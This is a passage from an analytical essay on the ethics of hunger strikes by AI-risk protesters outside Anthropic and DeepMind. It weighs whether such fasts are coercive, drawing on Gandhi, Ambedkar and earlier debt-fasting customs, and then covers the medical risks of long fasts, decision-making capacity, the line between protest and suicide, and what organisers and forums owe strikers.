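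Delmas, following the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, notes that some people call any way of constraining another person coercion, while others keep the word for wrongful constraint. Delmas uses it broadly, so she can call prison hunger strikes coercive and still defend them. Showing that the AI strikes are coercive in her sense therefore doesn't show that they are wrong. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a protest. In that sense, someone coerces you if he gets you to act by threatening that, if you refuse, he will make you worse off than you are entitled to be, and anything milder is only pressure.

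On Nozick's account, an act also has to succeed to count as coercion. A robber whose victim runs away has only attempted it. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind is known to have given any of the strikers what he asked for, so the strikers have at most attempted coercion.

### What a striker can threaten

A mugger threatens your life to get your money, but Delmas describes the hunger striker's threat as "your money or my life!" This surprising tactic works in prisons because the authorities have a duty to keep prisoners alive and well, and a prisoner who starves himself makes that duty very hard to carry out. Delmas compares this with a labour strike, since prisoners who refuse food stop the prison from keeping order and looking after them, much as workers who walk out stop their employer from making money.

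A man fasting on Howard Street does not stop Anthropic from doing anything, including training models. The company does not hold him in custody and has no duty to feed him, and he can go home whenever he likes. The AI strikers therefore lack what makes prison hunger strikes coercive on Delmas's account, and any coercion has to work through somebody's conscience or the company's reputation.

Pressure on someone's conscience can be enough to coerce them, so a protest can be coercive even if its main burden falls on the protester. People who defend hunger strikes often assume otherwise. Suppose a man tells his partner that he will kill himself if she leaves him. The harm would fall on him, but he is clearly coercing her, because she is entitled to leave without a death on her conscience.

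How closely an open-ended fast outside an AI company resembles this case depends on what the executives are entitled to do. The woman has every right to leave. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as the strikers believe, Amodei has no right to keep building it at everyone else's risk, and a striker who makes him feel guilty takes nothing he had a right to keep. If the strikers are wrong, Anthropic is a lawful business, and a man who threatened to die unless it stopped would be doing much the same as the man in the example. Whether the fast is coercive therefore depends on whether the strikers are right about AI, so a critic cannot use the charge of coercion to avoid that argument.

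However, a company might owe some things whether or not the strikers are right about the danger, and Callender's warning label is probably one of them. TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that AI might end humanity, and it is hard to see why users should hear less about this than investors. Delmas draws a similar line for prisons. A hunger strike may be justified if it gives the authorities a new reason to do what they already had reason to do, such as provide decent health care. It is presumptively unjustified if it pushes them towards something they should not have to do, and here she mentions the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, who went on hunger strike for a better PlayStation.

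### Fasting at a debtor's door

Some of the oldest known rules for hunger strikes concern debts. In early Ireland, a creditor who wanted to seize an ordinary debtor's goods gave him five days' notice. If the debtor was a chieftain, a judge, a bard or a bishop, the creditor also had to wait at his door without food. A debtor who ignored the fast owed double, but a creditor who kept fasting after receiving a proper offer lost his claim. Laurence Ginnell, who described these rules in an 1894 chapter, Library Ireland's *Distraint by Fasting*, thought the custom protected "the poor as against the mighty". Brehon Academy's *Fasting for Justice* suggests that the creditor most likely fasted only from dawn to dusk, so he missed the day's main meals but did not starve.

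The fast did not coerce the debtor, measured against what he was entitled to, because he already owed the money and the fast was a step in collecting it, much like a solicitor's letter. The AI strikers have no such debt to collect. Reichstadter believes that Anthropic owes everyone an end to the danger, but no court has agreed with him, and the obligation he claims does not come from a loan. The rule about offers, under which a striker should stop if the other side offers something reasonable, is easier to apply today because it depends on the striker's conduct rather than the validity of his claim. Reichstadter and Callender both do fairly well by that test, since Reichstadter would have stopped for a meeting and Callender for a page of text.

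India had a similar custom, called sitting dharna, in which a creditor starved himself at the debtor's door until he got his money. A glossary of Anglo-Indian words on the website Bibliomania quotes the legal historian Henry Maine, who wrote in 1875 that Hindus expected a supernatural punishment to follow if the debtor let the creditor starve. Some creditors hired a Brahmin, a member of the priestly caste, to starve in their place, because nobody doubted that causing a Brahmin's death would bring this punishment.

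The Indian Penal Code, which the British introduced, prohibited the practice as criminal intimidation. The same section covers a man who threatens to kill his own child in order to bring divine anger on someone else. Its drafters evidently understood that a person can terrorise others by threatening to harm himself or his own family.

The glossary also retells a story about a group of bards in Kathiawar, in western India, who fasted for three days at a town gate because a chief would not pay one of them. When that failed, they killed several of their own party, including two girls, and the unpaid bard burned himself to death while cursing the chief's descendants. When fasters hint that something worse will follow, that prospect makes the fast coercive, however peaceful the first few days are. None of the AI strikers has hinted at anything like that.

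### Gandhi's rules and Ambedkar's complaint

Mohandas Gandhi condemned many hunger strikes, though people who call them peaceful often cite him. According to Delmas, he thought that the English suffragettes and Irish republicans who refused food in prison were using violence and something close to blackmail. He saw his own fasts as pleas to his fellow Indians and, according to Inquest, mostly undertook them outside prison.

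Gandhi's main rule, set out in a 1924 letter, was that you may fast only against someone who loves you, and only to reform him, never to extort rights from him. A son, for example, may fast because his father drinks. Gandhi would not have fasted to reform General Dyer, who had ordered the massacre at Amritsar, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy. Gandhi seems to have thought that someone who cares about you may be moved by your suffering to reconsider what he is doing, while an enemy will only work out how your death would hurt him.

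The trouble with this rule is that people who love us are also the easiest to blackmail, as the man with the unhappy partner shows. Gandhi ran into this problem in 1918, during a strike by mill workers in Ahmedabad. He fasted to keep the workers to their pledge, but the mill owners were his friends, and they agreed to a settlement within three days. In his autobiography he called this a serious defect in the fast. He wrote that he could only plead with the owners, and that fasting against them would have been coercion. He had known that his fast would put pressure on them and had gone ahead anyway.

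This fast is probably the closest of Gandhi's to the AI strikes, because the people under pressure ran private companies. It suggests that a striker has to consider who will feel the pressure as well as whom he is addressing. Reichstadter's search for ten people of integrity at Anthropic sounds like the kind of appeal Gandhi approved of, and so does Trazzi's attempt to hold Hassabis to his own statements about safety. But a striker who means to persuade the staff can still put pressure on the management.

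The fast that drew the most serious charge of coercion was Gandhi's in 1932. The British government had decided to give the Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste system, seats in the provincial assemblies that only they could vote for, as well as a second vote in the general electorate. Gandhi objected that separate electorates would divide Hindus, and on 20 September he began a fast to the death. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the Untouchables, then agreed to negotiate. The resulting Poona Pact gave them more reserved seats (148 instead of 78, according to The Quint) but removed the separate electorates and the double vote, as Rural India Online's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 9)* explains.

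According to EBSCO, Gandhi indicated when he began his fast that he was not fasting against those who disagreed with him. Ambedkar rejected this and called the fast "a foul and filthy act" and "the worst form of coercion", according to The Quint.

Ambedkar had a strong case that Gandhi's fast was coercive. Gandhi was fasting against a decision of the British government, but Ambedkar had to give something up on behalf of the Untouchables, whom many Hindus would have blamed if Gandhi had died. The Untouchables had already secured separate electorates, so the fast threatened to make them worse off than they were entitled to be unless they surrendered that right. The extra seats they got in return don't make the fast less coercive, just as forcing someone to exchange their house for a bigger one is still coercion.

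Ambedkar also thought that Gandhi had fasted against the wrong people. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), he describes satyagraha, Gandhi's method of nonviolent resistance, as meant to melt an opponent's heart by suffering. He counts 21 fasts by Gandhi and finds none to end untouchability. Higher-caste Hindus revered Gandhi, so a fast to make them open their wells and temples to untouchables would have suited his method well.

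When Gandhi, then the most famous man in India, fasted in 1932, the Dalits, a despised minority, lost the separate electorates they had been granted. The man fasting outside Anthropic is a little-known 22-year-old, and his target is a company that has just listed on the stock market. If he succeeded completely and Anthropic stopped its research, some people with no say in the matter would lose out, such as patients who might have benefited from new medicines. They could make a complaint a little like that of Ambedkar, the Dalit leader, but it would be weaker because they would lose a benefit they had hoped for, not a political right they already held.

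Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, expanded Gandhi's distinction into three categories in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A satyagrahic fast aims at a change of heart in the opponent. A hunger strike aims to force the opponent to grant a demand, whether or not he changes his mind. The fast of moral pressure falls between the two and tries to influence people morally without openly forcing them. By this standard, Shadrach and Sheremet carried out fasts of moral pressure, although everyone, including the two of them, called their protests hunger strikes. Callender's protest is nearer to a hunger strike in Sharp's sense, since he would go home if Anthropic published his warning, even if its reasons were purely commercial.

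### The empty-threat dilemma

Before Trazzi began, an acquaintance told him that the game theory did not work, because DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he was not, nothing serious would happen. If he was, he would be throwing away a life that could do more good in other ways. Shadrach met a version of this argument online, where a commenter wrote that hunger strikes traditionally work because the people in charge do not want to watch the striker die or be blamed for it by the public. The commenter asked why anyone would change course when Shadrach had ruled out dying from the start.

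It helps to write down what a purely selfish target would consider. Let C be the cost of doing what the striker asks, p the chance that he dies if the target refuses, D the cost of his death to the target in guilt and reputation, and B the cost of the bad publicity from the fast itself. The target gives in if

C < p × D + B

If the striker is unwilling, p is zero and the first term on the right vanishes, which is the sense in which his threat is empty. But B remains, and a company may give way to bad publicity alone if the demand is easy enough to meet. Trazzi's conditional pledge has a low C because it binds DeepMind only if everyone else stops. The formula also leaves out persuasion. If Hassabis came to believe the strikers were right, he would no longer see the pledge as a loss.

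The argument that a hunger strike is coercive is stronger when the striker is willing to die. Someone who is prepared to die unless he gets his way is holding his own life hostage, and there are good reasons not to give in to people who take hostages. He doesn't wrong the hostage as a kidnapper does, but he still puts the company in the position of a family that receives a ransom note.

Sheremet had a good answer to the charge that he was holding his life hostage. He said he would stay for one to three weeks, so he would go home by the end of September even if DeepMind did nothing. Management could spare him only more hunger, which he had chosen. A time-limited strike is therefore a public appeal and not a threat. Shadrach replied similarly to his commenter. He said he wanted the attention of the general public, not only of people at AI companies, and that the fast had already clearly made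 his life worse, even though he did not intend to die.

An appeal like this may give the company no reason to act, but that is an objection to its effectiveness. A critic who says a fast puts no pressure on the company cannot fairly also call it coercive, although people who dislike a protest are often tempted to say both.

Trazzi gave his acquaintance a different answer, roughly that others might join if he went on hunger strike. Sheremet did join within days. But a sceptic pointed out that recruiting others doesn't resolve the dilemma. If the recruits are also unwilling to die, more people are just making the same appeal, and if one of them is willing, Trazzi has drawn that person into a greater risk than he would take himself.

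The most awkward case is the striker who leaves open how far he will go. Reichstadter said he would go on indefinitely, and nobody outside could tell how likely he was to do so. That uncertainty puts real pressure on an executive, who may worry about whether the striker means it. A striker who does not mean it, but knows that people think he might, benefits from a threat he would never admit to making. It would be more honest to announce a limit, as Shadrach did, and accept the loss of leverage.

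### Making the company look like a villain

The writer who had asked the strikers to stop also argued that hunger strikes are a tool for making the other side look like villains. Most protests try to show that a decision is bad, but a hunger strike, on this view, tries to show that the people who made the decision would rather let someone suffer or die than reconsider it.

Trazzi replied that he had never framed Hassabis as a villain. He was asking for a statement that seemed reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and he thought Google DeepMind might well agree. The critic answered that a hunger strike is the wrong tool if you do not want the public to think badly of someone who turns you down.

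Trazzi was probably sincere, but other people in the same discussion saw an advantage in what the critic disliked. One sceptic of the hunger strikes still called the conditional pledge a clever demand because DeepMind would give up so little by agreeing. Whatever the striker intends, refusing a demand looks worse when it is easy to meet. Another commenter thought that if a single chief executive answered the strikers, those who stayed silent would start to look villainous.

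No company is entitled to good press. If the fast leads newspaper readers to conclude that Anthropic is building something dangerous, and they are right, Anthropic has lost nothing it had a right to. It has a better complaint if readers conclude that it is starving the striker, because he is free to eat. A hunger strike tends to produce both conclusions, and a fair-minded striker would try to discourage the second.

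Callender invites the charge of coercion with a remark, quoted by Ferreira, about the bad press for Anthropic if he "had to" go past 40 days. By saying "had to", he makes the company responsible for the length of the fast, although he wrote the conditions himself and one of them lets him leave whenever he finds a better use for his time. A photograph in Pho's article shows a sign beside him with a count of the days. The number rises every morning that Anthropic does nothing, so he can increase the pressure without threatening anyone.

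The hunger strike looks a little like blackmail. You may reveal an embarrassing truth about your neighbour, and you may ask him for money, but you may not offer to keep quiet if he pays. So Callender's right to criticise Anthropic does not prove that he may use criticism as leverage. Unlike a blackmailer, though, he has no secret to sell. He has already told everyone what he thinks, he asks for no money, and the warning he wants would give the public more information. His leverage is closer to that of a customer who complains loudly outside a shop until the manager puts up a notice.

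### Companies, people and elected governments

Pressure that would be wrong against an elected government may be acceptable against a company. In *Domination and Disobedience*, Aitchison defends some coercive protest even in democracies. He rejects a standard liberal view that people may need coercion to resist an authoritarian regime but should not use it in a democracy, where it conflicts with majority rule and mutual respect. One of his reasons is that powerful interests distort the open debate that view relies on.

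The liberal objection applies only weakly to a fast outside an AI company. Nobody elected Amodei or Hassabis, and the people their decisions might endanger cannot vote on those decisions. Consumers boycott companies and workers strike against them, and nobody thinks this overrules the majority. A defender of the companies could reply that they operate under laws made by elected legislatures, so protesters who want to stop them should persuade voters. But the law does not require a company to train a model, so the company can choose to stop without breaking the law or overriding a vote.

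Callender would accept a halt by executive order, which would bypass the legislature, but he also asks Californians to lobby for a special legislative session, which is ordinary democratic politics. Shadrach's treaty would also require governments to act, but he could hardly have coerced them, since he neither threatened to die nor made the end of his fast depend on the treaty.

In "Fragility as Strength", Aitchison places hunger strikes somewhere between ordinary dissent and violent militancy, and defends them as a substitute form of political participation for people without political rights. Kourakis, in *Migrant hunger strikes as radical recognition*, uses this work to defend hunger strikes by detained migrants, which governments often dismiss as blackmail or mental illness. The defence suits the AI strikers less well, because they spoke to journalists, published essays and organised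 marches. Shadrach comes closest to Aitchison's case, because he lives in India and has no vote in the United States or China, the two countries he most wanted to make a treaty with each other, but he was still free to argue for it in public.

It also matters whether the pressure falls on a company or on a person. A company has no conscience, so a fast can pressure it only through its reputation, as a boycott would. But the strikers of 2025 addressed Amodei and Hassabis by name, and a fast can also weigh on a person's conscience. Chief executives have to expect public criticism as part of the job, but not a stranger who makes survival depend on their response. An open-ended fast begins to resemble the threat to the partner for this reason. Most of Callender's demands name the company or a government, so they put less of this pressure on individuals.

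### Whether giving in invites more strikes

The Australian minister who spoke of emotional blackmail also had a practical worry, because his department had advised him that if he gave in to one asylum seeker, hundreds or thousands of others would go on hunger strike the next day. An AI company could have the same worry. Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's before either had won anything, and Callender has announced that if Anthropic publishes the warning, he will take the same demand to OpenAI.

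If Anthropic gave in and a second strike followed at OpenAI, that would be bad only if the demand were bad. If Anthropic ought to warn its users, OpenAI probably should too, and the strike there would spread a good practice. The precedent argument is stronger against a company that gives in to a demand it believes is wrong, because doing so teaches people that a hunger strike can work after argument has failed.

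A hunger strike is also much harder to copy than a petition. Delmas argues that prisons could feasibly recognise a right to hunger strike partly because starving oneself is so gruelling, and the same hardship should keep trivial strikes outside AI companies rare. But the people most willing to starve do not always have good judgement or the best cause. Breivik, for example, threatened a hunger strike in prison over demands that included a newer PlayStation.

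Delmas's proposals for prisons suggest a way to respond without rewarding the fast. She would have the authorities record a striker's complaint, arrange independent medical care, let him talk to journalists and open an inquiry, but would not require them to grant his demands. An AI company has fewer duties to a protester outside its office than a prison has to its inmates, but it could still answer his argument in public, as it would answer a serious critic who was not fasting. If Amodei had written a reply to Reichstadter's letter on that basis, the only precedent would have been that Anthropic answers serious letters. Granting a meeting on day 25 because the striker looked ill would have set a worse precedent by rewarding the fast.

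The argument that yielding would set a precedent is often misapplied. It gives the company a reason to refuse the striker's demand, but it does not show that the striker was wrong to make it.

### How the end condition changes the judgement

Suppose the same man, outside the same office, says that he will fast for two weeks and then go home. He makes no threat, however large his demand. Sheremet could have asked DeepMind to close down altogether and he still would not have coerced anyone. The fast might have been foolish, but management could have waited it out with a clear conscience.

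If a striker says instead that he will fast until a doctor tells him to stop, death is unlikely, but the people inside the company don't know how long they will have to watch him decline. How coercive the strike is then depends largely on how strict the limit is. Trazzi named no last day, and he stopped after a week on the advice of two doctors. Callender has chosen his own thresholds and talks of 40 days or more. The ten Irish republicans who starved to death in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days, so planning to reach day 40 comes close to a threat even if the striker has no wish to die. Callender could fix much of this by publishing his thresholds and letting an independent doctor apply them.

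Reichstadter said he would fast until the chief executive, Amodei, met him. A meeting is a small request, and Amodei is normally free to decline to meet a stranger. But the less a striker asks for, the harder it is to refuse him if he might die. An open-ended fast for a small favour can therefore be more coercive than a two-week fast for an enormous one. Reichstadter probably never meant to die for a meeting, but for 30 days Amodei could not be sure of that.

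None of the five strikers threatened to starve himself to death unless a company stopped. Such an ultimatum would be coercive unless the company had no right to continue, and a striker would need to be very sure about the danger of AI before risking his life on the belief that it had no such right.

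## Self-harm and what others owe a hunger striker

A hunger striker who threatens nobody can still ruin his health or die. The people around him have to decide whether to help him carry on, try to talk him out of it, or step in. Their choice depends on how much danger he is in and whether the decision to fast is really his own.

### What a long fast does to the body

For the first few days without food, the body runs mostly on stored sugar, and then it switches mainly to fat. A healthy adult who keeps drinking water can live on these reserves for weeks. But muscle strength and resistance to infection fall measurably within three days, according to the Department of Health's *Guidelines for the clinical management of people refusing food* (2009), which advise staff in British prisons and immigration removal centres.

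Over the next few weeks the body breaks down muscle as well as fat. The heart copes less well with strain, the liver and kidneys work less well, and many people become depressed or apathetic. Someone who was well nourished at the start and keeps drinking usually has little risk of dying of malnutrition for at least six to eight weeks, but a severe illness can shorten this to three weeks. Starving people mostly die of infections or organ failure, so a striker can be close to death without looking skeletal.

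The second month is much more dangerous. According to Prospect's *Dissidence and Protest*, an article about British prisoners linked to the group Palestine Action, damage to the brain and organs can become irreversible from day 35, and death is a real risk from day 45. UN experts warned of organ failure, lasting neurological damage and disturbed heart rhythms as the same prisoners entered their second month. Two of the prisoners were still refusing food after about 60 days, when medical experts cited in Middle East Eye's *'Close to death'* warned that the risk of death and irreversible harm was rising sharply.

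These dates are less exact than they look, because researchers can't run a trial in which volunteers starve. Haselwarter, Wild and Kuehlmeyer (2021), in *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, give an average survival time of two to three months for a person of normal weight. That seems optimistic compared with the Irish strike of 1981, in which the shortest fatal fast lasted 46 days. Anyone who also refuses water can die within one or two weeks, though none of the hunger strikers outside AI labs is known to have refused it.

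Reichstadter's 30 days were therefore unlikely to kill a healthy man of 45, though an infection in the last week could have killed him. Callender, if he is still fasting, will reach day 35 on 27 December and day 40 on New Year's Day. He talks of going past 40 days, a stage at which some of the damage may be permanent.

### Why eating again is dangerous

A hunger striker is still in danger after starting to eat again. Starvation uses up the body's phosphate, potassium, magnesium and vitamins, although blood tests may not show how little is left. When food arrives, the cells switch back to burning sugar and quickly draw these minerals out of the blood, while the body retains too much salt and water. *Management of Refeeding Syndrome in Medical Inpatients* (Reber, Friedli and colleagues, 2019) lists organ failure and an irregular heartbeat among the results. The sudden demand for vitamin B1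 can also cause Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory.

Doctors learned how dangerous refeeding can be at the end of the Second World War. As *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* recounts, rescuers gave survivors of the Nazi camps plenty of food, and many of them sickened and died. Teuta Hoxha, one of the Palestine Action prisoners, ended her hunger strike after 58 days but remained at significant risk from refeeding, according to Novara Media's *Two Palestine Action Hunger Strikers at Risk of Imminent Death* (2026).

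The Department of Health considers anyone who has refused food for more than a few days potentially at risk, and it says a hospital is probably the safest place for people at higher risk to start eating again. It acknowledges that there is no hard evidence on how best to do this. So if Anthropic met Callender's demand by publishing his warning on day 40, he could still need urgent medical care.

### How doctors decide whether to respect a refusal

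British prison doctors used to force-feed hunger strikers. In 1909, when suffragettes were refusing food in prison and suicide was still a crime, a court held that the Home Office had to preserve prisoners' health even if that meant feeding them by force. By 1995 the law had changed, and a High Court judgment made clear that prisoners of sound mind may refuse to be fed.

The main international guide for doctors is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017). It rules out force-feeding anyone who has made an informed and voluntary refusal, even when the refusal will predictably harm them. Doctors may not make treatment conditional on ending the strike or put undue pressure on the striker to end it, but they must explain plainly what the strike is doing to the striker's health.

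A refusal binds the doctor only if the striker has decision-making capacity, meaning he can understand, weigh and communicate the decision. *Redesigning Prison Healthcare* adds that he must be able to retain the relevant information. In practice, he has to understand that going without food will eventually kill him, still know this a few minutes later, weigh it against his reasons for fasting, and tell the doctor what he wants.

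English law presumes that an adult has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that he lacks it. A doctor who thinks a hunger striker lacks capacity has to show that an impairment of the mind or brain prevents him from making this particular decision. A psychiatric diagnosis alone does not prove this, since someone with a history of depression may understand the risks of a fast as well as anyone.

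A striker can also lose capacity during the fast. Long fasts can cause confusion, memory loss and psychotic episodes, so an assessment on day five is not a reliable guide to the striker's state of mind on day 45. The Department of Health therefore advises an assessment within the first seven to ten days, before the striker is too weak for a thorough one. The Declaration of Malta requires doctors to check every day whether the striker wants to continue.

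The decision must also be free from pressure. Prison officers, families and fellow strikers can all apply it, so the doctor should speak to each striker in private. A striker who goes on because he is ashamed to be the first to stop has not really chosen to go on, even if he understands every risk.

Some strikers write down in advance what they want doctors to do once they can no longer speak. In England, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. A valid refusal still binds doctors after the striker loses consciousness. The Declaration of Malta generally allows doctors to override a well-informed and voluntary instruction only if the situation has changed radically since the striker gave it. If a company met the striker's demand while he was unconscious, for example, doctors would have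 good reason to think his refusal no longer applied.

### When the striker is free to go home

The World Medical Association wrote the Declaration mainly for prisons and detention centres, where the doctor may work for the same authority that the striker is protesting against. Someone on hunger strike outside an AI lab can choose their own doctor, talk to anyone and leave whenever they like. But nobody there has a duty to check on their health, whereas a prison has to record missed meals and offer examinations. A striker who avoids doctors may therefore get no medical attention until they collapse.

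Strikers who are free from coercion by the authorities may still be coerced by other strikers. Haselwarter and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and paramedics who had worked at the German asylum seekers' camp, where the strikers eventually stopped drinking as well as eating. The strikers and their supporters decided who could enter. When one striker privately asked a volunteer doctor for water, the doctor brought some, and somebody noticed. The doctor then had to promise the whole camp not to bring water again, whoever asked, or lose access to all the patients.

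One of the volunteer doctors began taking payment from the city on the fourth day, arguing that working with the city gave access to medical equipment. When the strikers found out, they stopped letting that doctor in. One of the city's own medical advisers never got into the camp and had to judge the danger from other medics' reports. Some interviewees suspected that ringleaders were running the strike. That suspicion needs some caution, because the researchers spoke to them three or four years later and did not interview any strikers. But the account of the water is hard to dismiss, because it comes from the doctor who brought it.

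No one has reported anything like this outside Anthropic or DeepMind. One or two people sat at each door, and any of them could have bought food. The pressure on them was more likely to come from an audience. Shadrach was streaming his fast to the viewers he hoped to win over, and a striker who has told thousands of people about his fast may find it embarrassing to stop.

If a striker who is not in custody collapses, an ambulance crew will normally treat him unless it knows of a valid refusal, and nobody has reported that any of the five AI strikers signed one. This gives strikers some protection, but it is limited, because most of the German strikers who went to hospital started fasting again afterwards.

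### Protest and suicide

In English law, a person who refuses treatment and dies as a result has not committed suicide, and a doctor who respects the refusal has not assisted a suicide. Most hunger strikers would agree that they are not attempting suicide, since they want something other than death and would eat if they got it. The World Medical Association says that hunger strikers rarely wish to die, although some are prepared to. One of the German emergency doctors recalled that nobody in the camp wanted to die and that the strikers accepted every treatment the doctor proposed.

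This suggests a simple test, which is to ask what the striker would do if his demand were met tomorrow. Reichstadter would have gone in to meet Amodei. A suicidal person might be disappointed or make a new demand.

The test works less well when the demand is impossible. If a man says he will fast until every AI company in the world shuts down, he cannot expect anyone to meet his condition, and he will live only if he changes his mind. He may be exaggerating for effect, but someone who wanted to die and wanted the death to mean something could make the same announcement. It therefore helps to check whether a striker has named other conditions for stopping. Callender's list has several, including finding a better use for his time, which seems an unlikely thing for a suicidal person to write down.

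Intentions can also change during a fast. Starvation can cause depression, so a striker who began fasting to win a demand, and fully intended to live, may care much less about living by the sixth week. His sign and his letter to the chief executive will be the same as on the first day, so only someone who talks to him regularly is likely to notice the change.

Another unclear case is the striker who wants to suffer but does not want to die. *Self-harm as a form of resistance in the juvenile detention center*, a study of a youth prison in East Germany, notes that people usually count hunger strikes as nonviolent protest, although one can also see them as violence against one's own body. That description is fair, but a hunger strike still differs from the self-harm that psychiatrists treat. A person who hurts himself to cope with distress usually gets some relief from the injury. A hunger striker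 accepts the injury to get attention, and would presumably be glad to get the same attention without it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a sick person as a protester. The Brook House Inquiry, which investigated a British immigration removal centre, found that staff had not routinely considered safeguarding procedures when detainees refused food or fluids, even where the refusal should have raised concern about mental illness or suicide. A witness said staff reinterpreted symptoms of mental illness as bad behaviour. Passers-by who see a political slogan on a placard could likewise miss signs of mental illness.

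### Was the Anthropic strike "delusional self-harm"?

Soon after Reichstadter began his strike, a commenter in an online discussion admitted they had no good way to tell legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm", but thought this strike looked more like the second. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can work by drawing attention or by coercing its target, and that this one could do neither, because the news would mostly reach people who already agreed with Reichstadter and Anthropic would not give in. The commenter thought the remaining purpose might be to show loyalty to other radicals. Believing that the strike would harm Reichstadter and encourage others to copy him, the commenter reported the post to the moderators and argued that the forum should not make such behaviour visible.

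Decision-making capacity is the kind of test the commenter was missing, and on the public evidence Reichstadter passes it comfortably. He had fasted for about two weeks in 2022, so he knew what the early stages felt like. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he gave his reasons in an orderly way. He said that companies were racing to build more powerful AI and that experts had warned it could destroy life on Earth, and he asked readers to take those warnings seriously. He also told several journalists what he wanted, and he stopped after 30 days. Still, a troubled person can write a clear letter, and a public statement cannot replace a private interview with a doctor.

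A fear can be exaggerated, as many people think Reichstadter's is, without being a delusion. Psychiatrists generally use the word for a belief that does not change in response to evidence and that the person's community does not share. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed statements about the risk of extinction, and so has Amodei, the executive Reichstadter wanted to meet. It would be odd to call the belief a symptom in Reichstadter but a reasonable concern in Amodei.

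The commenter's best arguments were about whether the strike would achieve anything. Reichstadter could have been right about the danger of AI but wrong to think that fasting would reduce it. That would make his decision unwise, and adults with capacity are free to make unwise decisions. The commenter may have meant "delusional" only in the everyday sense of "unrealistic", which would be a reason to argue with Reichstadter but not to treat him as ill.

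### When despair makes the decision

The harder worry is that someone can understand every fact about a fast and still decide badly because he has lost hope. Psychiatrists have a similar problem with anorexia nervosa. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* explains that patients who refuse life-saving food often pass the usual tests of mental capacity. They know they may die, but they fear gaining weight more. The paper suggests that doctors should also consider whether the illness has distorted the patient's values. If it has, they could treat her as lacking capacity even though she understands everything they tell her.

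A person who despairs about extinction might pass the usual tests in the same way. Suppose he expects AI to kill everyone by 2030. When a doctor tells him that a long fast could damage his kidneys for life, he replies that he has only a few years left anyway. He has understood the doctor and answered logically. But he would give the same answer whether he had reached his forecast by reading and argument or was depressed and had found in AI a reason for a hopelessness he already felt.

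Shadrach's rule against fasting to death has one exception, for the case where superintelligence is probably less than a year away. A decision to die could therefore depend on a forecast. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and people's forecasts tend to become more pessimistic when their mood worsens. If he became depressed, he might think superintelligence more likely to arrive within a year and also value his own life less, and each change would seem to confirm the other. It would be safer never to let such a decision depend on an estimate that his mood could change.

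Still, it would be risky to extend the proposal about anorexia to protest. The fear of gaining weight is part of an illness that doctors can identify on other grounds, whereas a political conviction is not a symptom. If doctors could set aside a refusal because they found its motives strange, they could overrule most protesters. Soviet psychiatrists used similar reasoning to lock up dissidents.

It is better to look for signs of despair apart from the belief about AI. A friend might ask whether the striker has plans for next year, whether he still enjoys anything, whether he felt this hopeless before he had heard of superintelligence, and what would change his mind. Someone who says that nothing could change it and that he would be glad to die needs help quickly, however good his arguments are. Trazzi and Callender both seem to have kept thinking about the future. Trazzi stopped on medical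 advice and went on to make a film, and Callender wrote that he might leave to work on human cognition.

### Imitation

The commenter who wanted the strike hidden was right, at least, that others would copy it. Trazzi wrote during his strike that he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter, and Sheremet followed Trazzi. Within about two weeks, four men had begun fasts, including Shadrach in India.

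The copycat strikes were not obviously more dangerous than the original, and Sheremet and Shadrach both limited their risk in advance. But a finished strike also gives later strikers a length to beat. Reichstadter's 30 days were the longest of the 2025 fasts, and a year later Callender was talking about more than 40. Nobody knows whether he chose the figure with Reichstadter in mind, but a fifth or sixth striker might understandably feel that two weeks would no longer impress anyone.

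The most serious evidence about imitation comes from Michael Biggs's count of protest self-immolations in the decades after a monk burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963. Biggs treats that death, which newspapers reported around the world, as the model for those that followed. Many of them came close together, especially during a dispute in India over university places.

People copying each other can produce clusters like this, but so can a shared grievance that makes many people desperate at the same time. Both probably happened. Most of these people were strangers to the ones they copied, so the people they copied could not have talked them out of it.

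Hunger strikes are different because they take weeks, and almost everyone who starts one survives. The step from one to the other is not automatic, and nothing suggests that any of the AI strikers has considered it. The worry is that a stranger who already feels hopeless will conclude from the coverage that people who really believe in the danger are willing to sacrifice their bodies. A striker cannot be responsible for everything a stranger does, but he can make that conclusion less likely by saying publicly that he wants to live and that nobody should risk their life for the cause, as the critic who asked the 2025 strikers to stop had already told them.

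### What organisers, forums and journalists owe a striker

An organiser's first duty is to avoid recruiting strikers. Someone who is asked to join after a speech about courage may find it hard to say no, so the choice is less clearly his own than if he had decided alone. In *Hunger Strike Basic Guidelines*, written for a university fast over Gaza, rupamarya recommended a support team and wanted every participant to get clearance from a therapist beforehand. Therapist clearance is sensible for people striking outside AI labs too, since some will be frightened young people who have spent months reading about the end of the world.

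The support team should not be the only people who see the striker. Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition by video, which was kind, but a man three weeks into his own fast is not well placed to tell someone else to stop. The striker needs a doctor whom the group did not appoint and cannot dismiss, and time alone with that doctor. He also needs to know that nobody will be disappointed if he quits. Organisers can make this believable by thanking people who stop early as warmly as those who carry on.

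Forums have a harder choice. If moderators had removed the post about Reichstadter, fewer people might have copied him. But he was sitting on a public street and talking to reporters, so the news would have got out anyway, and the forum would have lost the arguments against what he was doing. If friends can't discuss a striker online, he may also hear only from admirers. The most detailed plea for the strikers to stop appeared in a forum discussion of this kind, and Trazzi read it and replied at length.

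It seems better to leave the discussion up and remove the parts that could do harm, such as tips on fasting for longer, taunts that a striker is not serious unless he is ready to die, and praise for dying. If someone writes as though he wants to die, moderators should contact him privately and point him to a crisis line, whatever he says about AI. Livestreams need closer attention than written posts because viewers may see someone collapse.

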